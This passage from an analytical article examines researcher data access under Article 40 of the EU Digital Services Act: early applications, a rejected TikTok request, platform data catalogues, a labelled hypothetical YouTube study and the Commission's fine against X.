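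The final act provides for much less. Article 14 was renamed from "Independent advisory mechanisms" to "Independent expert consultation". A coordinator can choose to consult experts before issuing a reasoned request or deciding on an amendment. The experts must sign a declaration that they have no ties to the platform or the applicants and no interest in the outcome. The draft's recital referred to consulting "experts and bodies", but the final one mentions only experts. A coordinator could presumably still ask an organisation to find them.

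The biggest difference is that the act provides for expert consultation only before the platform supplies any data, so the experts have no set role in checking whether the data are complete. Tromble and de Vreese concluded from the pilot that how platforms provide data matters as much to Article 40 as how researchers are vetted. Their researchers suspected that records were missing but ran out of time to check. A permanent body could have learned over time what each platform holds, while a researcher with a single dataset has little to compare it with.

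The pilot also gave some support to the idea that an intermediary would save time. Tromble and de Vreese found that one could make vetting considerably more efficient if the deadlines were realistic. But the pilot was a rehearsal with two projects, and the Irish regulator did not finish its part.

The regulators have taken on the role themselves. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the coordinators as intermediaries between researchers and platforms. Matheson's list of the parties to an Irish request includes a mediator and an expert appointed by the regulator, but not the kind of standing body the working group wanted.

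### The first applications

By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission said the coordinators were still assessing the applications.

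Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS said in a conference talk that coordinators had not approved any application for non-public data by mid-September. This comes from notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), not from an official count. If the report is right, the standard 80 working days had by then run out for all 49 applications without an approval. The act allows extensions, and Weller said that coordinators went through several rounds of questions with researchers before they would consider approval.

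The best-documented refusal concerns TikTok. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application by two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, who wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's API, and for non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

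The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, told them that they had failed five of the seven criteria. They had not proved their affiliation, shown enough independence from commercial interests or met the security requirements. They had also not justified the data and time frames, or explained what they could publish without compromising people's privacy.

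Some of this was avoidable. The researchers worked full time at their universities, but their proof of employment was not in English or Irish, the only languages in which Coimisiún na Meán, the authority that made the decision, assesses documents. The team had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but learned that the Dutch coordinator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion in an Irish procedure. The draft act's five-day check might have caught the language problem in the first week. The draft act would also have obliged coordinators to state which languages they accept.

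The other reasons show more about the standard of proof. Two members of the team had taken part in an earlier trial of Article 40 procedures, and their security plans followed practices that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They accepted much of the blame and defended strict safeguards for such sensitive data, but they had applied more than three months before the Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants. The failure on commercial independence also supports Vermeulen's warning that the phrase needed interpretation.

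Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time, according to its *Researcher Survey Report* (2025). The regulator expected many applications, so it encouraged researchers in the EU to apply first through their own country's coordinator. This spreads the early checks across countries, but the final assessment remains in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi say that the authorities have considerably limited resources and that weak applications take up space in a long queue. Studies of several platforms add to the workload because each platform requires a separate application.

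National coordinators are also short of staff. *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the German government planned no more posts for platform supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's coordinator, although it had far fewer staff than it was calculated to need. For most platforms the German regulator gives only the initial opinion, so understaffing would mainly affect the help and early checking that German applicants receive.

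## Which data can be requested to study recommender systems

Coordinators decide who receives non-public data, but researchers must decide what to request. In *The Keys to the Kingdom*, Vermeulen argued that researchers need data on a platform's design as well as on the people who abuse it. Most of the platforms' measures against disinformation targeted the people who spread it, and few changed the features that determine how far a story spreads. Platforms design these features to keep users engaged, because engaged users see more targeted ads. People who spread false stories use the same features as other influencers and marketers, so removing them leaves those features available to others who would do the same.

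His best evidence was an internal Facebook report, obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, which found that 64% of people who joined an extremist group did so only because Facebook's algorithm recommended it. He also cited a study in which more than a quarter of the most viewed YouTube videos about the coronavirus contained false or misleading information. That is weaker evidence about design, because a video can become popular mainly through searches and shared links, and only YouTube has the records that would show how viewers reached it.

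Researchers also need platform data to act as the "pathfinders" and "quasi-auditors" that Vermeulen described in 2022. Even Facebook's fact-checking partners did not know how well their efforts reduced the spread of misinformation. Vermeulen expected researchers' results to help the independent auditors and the Commission judge whether a company complies with the DSA. Researchers cannot replace those auditors because researchers choose their own questions and need not examine the whole service.

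### What each kind of data can show

Recital 12 of the October 2024 draft of the delegated act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), listed examples of data that researchers could request. The adopted act has the list in recital 13, with small changes. The list includes users' profiles and networks, advertising prices and the goods sold on a platform, but four other entries matter most for recommender systems.

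Exposure and engagement histories record what a platform showed each person and what that person then watched, clicked or shared. Researchers can use them to measure how much harmful material reached users, which users saw it and whether the amount grew over time. The histories do not show why the system chose those items, and they may omit items it evaluated but did not recommend.

Data used to personalise recommendations include signals such as past viewing or interests inferred from it. Researchers can learn from them, for example, that a system treats a teenager's long pause on a dieting video as a reason to show more such videos. But a list of signals does not show how much each one matters, and even a full account of the ranking would not show how the recommendations affect people.

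In an A/B test, a company shows one random group of users the existing feed and another a changed version, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the change. Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* calls these tests the gold standard for measuring the effect of a specific change, and notes that platforms usually rely on them to decide whether to launch it. However, the company chooses what to test and measure, so a test of whether a new feed increases viewing time may include no data on misinformation.

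The act covers data that platforms hold, so it does not oblige them to run new experiments for researchers. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms would prefer researchers to propose hypotheses and let the company test them. Such tests could produce good causal evidence, but the researchers would depend on the company to run them properly and report everything relevant.

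Moderation data cover the content and accounts a platform has acted against, and the systems it uses to do so. Researchers can compare these data with exposure histories to see how many people saw a video before the platform removed it. They cannot tell from moderation records how much harmful material the platform missed.

The adopted list adds changelogs, which record changes to a system, to the moderation data. An earlier collaboration between Meta and about two dozen academics shows why they matter. The published research did not disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms around the 2020 US election. Pierri and colleagues recount that a later independent analysis found the research had therefore made Meta's platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were. Article 15 of the European Commission's final act also requires platforms to supply documentation,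 including changelogs and codebooks that explain what each field in a dataset means.

### Data inventories

Researchers cannot easily ask for a dataset if they do not know it exists. Vermeulen called this problem "unknown unknowns", Donald Rumsfeld's phrase, and thought that data inventories would reduce it. A researcher who could see what a platform holds would spend less time on requests for data that do not exist. *Seeing in the dark*, a journal article on Article 40, describes the same difficulty. Under the law, researchers should request only data that are necessary and proportionate, but they must define their requests with partial knowledge of the platform.

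Vermeulen also pointed out that the inventories do not limit what researchers may request, and that the recital's examples were within scope whether or not a platform listed them. The adopted text confirms his reading. Under recital 8, the inventories, now called "DSA data catalogues", need not be exhaustive and should not limit applications. The means of access that a platform suggests in its catalogue do not bind the coordinator either.

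This protects researchers if a company publishes a short list, but it also allows the company to do so. Under Recital 8, platforms should include, in particular, data on the risks they have identified and the measures they have taken. A pathfinder looking for a risk that the company overlooked may find little in the catalogue. Tech Policy Press also warned that if a platform objects that it lacks the data, an incomplete catalogue gives the researcher and the coordinator little to check that claim against.

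There is little evidence on the quality of the catalogues. In May 2026, more than six months after the act took effect, the platforms were still describing their work to make the catalogues available, according to the European Commission. GESIS's *Data Catalogue Monitor* tracks the catalogue pages of 25 platforms because companies can edit them at any time without publishing a record of the changes. By 19 August 2026, it had found 655 changes and classed 45 as significant.

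The monitor counts edits to the catalogues but does not assess their quality, and even the changes it labels "significant" may matter little to researchers. It sorts changes partly with a small language model, which in one run classified an updated link to Pornhub's transparency reports as substantive. There seems to be no published study of how complete the catalogues are. Researchers have other guides, including an August 2025 paper in which EDMO described the data that platforms collect and matched them to risks under the DSA.

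### A worked request

A university team might study whether YouTube's recommendations amplify misinformation about COVID-19, one of the questions Vermeulen raised in 2022. The request below is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented.

The systemic risk is a negative effect on public health. To measure amplification, the team needs something to compare the recommendations with. It chooses a version of YouTube that recommends videos without using a person's viewing history, and asks for:

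- the records of any A/B test in which YouTube randomly gave some users personalised recommendations and others non-personalised ones;
- the videos recommended to a sample of users in each group, with the time, the position on the screen and whether the user watched;
- the titles and transcripts of those videos, including any that YouTube later removed;
- a log of changes to ranking and moderation during the test.

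Viewing histories can reveal health problems or political opinions, so the team proposes replacing names with codes, using broad age groups and analysing the records in a secure environment. If the coordinator requires such an environment, it must obtain documentation from the operator under Article 9 of the delegated act, showing that each researcher has an individual login, that the operator keeps records of access and that there is enough computing power for the project.

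Reviewers then compare a random sample of the recommended videos with the advice of health authorities at the time. They do not know which group received each video, so their expectations cannot favour one result. They find misinformation in 3% of recommendations in the personalised group and 2% in the non-personalised group:

**Amplification ratio = 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5**

Personalisation increased the share of misleading videos by half, from 20 to 30 in every 1,000 recommendations. The number each person sees could rise by more. If people in the personalised group stay longer and see 200 recommendations a week, while the others see 150, the personalised group gets six misleading recommendations a week and the others get three. The team should report both results, since the ratio of 1.5 does not reflect the extra time people spend on the service.

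Averages can also hide large differences between people, as a few users might receive most of the misinformation while everyone else sees almost none. The comparison tests only the effect of personalisation. A non-personalised list of popular videos could promote misinformation too, so a ratio of 1 would not mean YouTube's recommendations were harmless.

With exposure logs alone, the team would know that 3% of personalised recommendations contained misinformation, but not what the same people would otherwise have seen. Someone might watch a vaccine conspiracy video because a relative sent a link, and then be recommended similar ones. The logs would show that this person saw more misinformation than most users, but the difference could come from the person's interests, the relative's link, the recommender system or all of them.

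Article 38 of the DSA guarantees users the option to switch personalisation off, but the team could not solve this problem by studying people who have done so. Those users may differ from people who leave it on, for instance by being more wary of what platforms show them. Random assignment makes the two groups similar before the test begins.

If YouTube had never run a suitable test, it could ask the coordinator to amend the request because the data do not exist. The team might then compare recommendations before and after a known change to the ranking system. This comparison would be weaker evidence, because a new wave of infections or a news story could change what people watch in the same week.

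As far as is known, no study of this kind has yet appeared under Article 40(4). The European Commission's summary of the first 49 applications does not mention recommender systems, but it lists only the main subjects, so some of the projects may involve them.

### What public data add

The team could answer part of its question without a coordinator's approval. Public videos would show how much COVID-19 misinformation is available on YouTube and how many views it gets, though not which users YouTube recommended it to. Researchers can also use public data to check what a company supplies.

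Much of that checking depends on scraping, the automated collection of what a website or app displays. The legal scholar Daphne Keller gives examples in Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025). Researchers used scraping to find that a supposedly representative sample of posts in TikTok's research API contained far too many videos uploaded on Saturdays. Others found that the API omitted videos by TikTok itself and by Taylor Swift. Scraping can also capture the order in which a platform displays content, which an API may not include.

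Another method is data donation, in which users share data from their own accounts. Tech Policy Press' *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* credits projects such as Mozilla's YouTube Regrets with revealing patterns in recommendations that API research would miss. But donors may differ from other users, and the files people get from platforms are often incomplete.

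Scott and Seiling (*In Critical Condition*, 2025) report that researchers who get public data through platforms' official channels often receive incomplete or inaccurate data, as comparisons with scraped data have shown. X's application form had 11 required fields, and Meta's had 53 questions. Most applicants got a decision within one or two months, but some waited more than 200 days. X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok prohibited public-interest scraping in their terms of service, which made it legally risky for researchers to check the official data against scraped data.

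The Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Meta and TikTok in 2025. According to *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026), the Commission's view was that burdensome procedures and tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The paper adds that the size of these gaps was still largely unknown.

Researchers can also cite these defects when they apply for non-public data. Under the draft act, applicants could request data only if no other source would serve their purpose. Recital 13 of the final act lets them justify a request by showing that the data available elsewhere are unreliable or in an unsuitable format.

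### The 2023 open letter

Civil society groups had called for better public data during the Commission's 2023 consultation. AlgorithmWatch's open letter *The DSA must ensure public data for public interest research* (2023) grew out of a meeting with the Mozilla Foundation and other experts that April. Its signatories wanted public data to include historical records and everything a logged-in user can see. They asked platforms to publish a changelog of what is publicly accessible, and to offer APIs without blocking scraping or data donation.

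They also wanted access to be free or nearly free, and open to journalists and to researchers outside the EU. Platforms would approve a researcher or organisation for at least three years, without reviewing each new project. This would suit people who monitor recommendations during an election, because they often do not know beforehand what they will need to investigate. Rejected applicants could appeal to an independent body.

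Sixteen groups and Brandon Silverman, a co-founder of CrowdTangle, signed the letter. AWO is not listed as a signatory. Mozilla, which Vermeulen had advised, and Tromble's institute at George Washington University are listed, and both have ties to AWO's work. Neither those ties nor the missing signature shows whether AWO agreed with the letter.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) concerns X's verification checkmarks, its advertising library and researchers' access to public data under Article 40(12). The Commission said in its press release that X prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data and put unnecessary barriers in the way of those who applied for access.

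Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of the fine to researcher access. They are not neutral observers, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X. However, many of their details come from X's internal documents as described in the decision. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on requests part-time.

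X had also rejected projects about how people misuse the service, arguing that research must concern the characteristics of its systems. Vermeulen had criticised platforms for the opposite emphasis, saying they concentrated on bad actors and neglected their own design. The Commission held that research can qualify whether it concerns users, content or design. Researchers may also collect data from outside the EU when the comparison helps them understand a risk inside it.

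The decision supports several demands in the open letter. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission held that platforms cannot refuse access to public data because an applicant lives outside the EU or has no institutional affiliation, that X must provide free access, and that X's terms may not forbid eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission did not find X in breach over the length of access it gave, so the decision gives less support to the demand for three years of access. Laureline Lemoine of AWO explained the decision and its consequences for civil society in a webinar for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation.

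X, xAI Holdings and Elon Musk each appealed to the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Meanwhile, X had to propose remedies. The European Commission reported in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (16 July 2026) that X would screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping.

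The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, found the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes, and an external auditor must then assess them.
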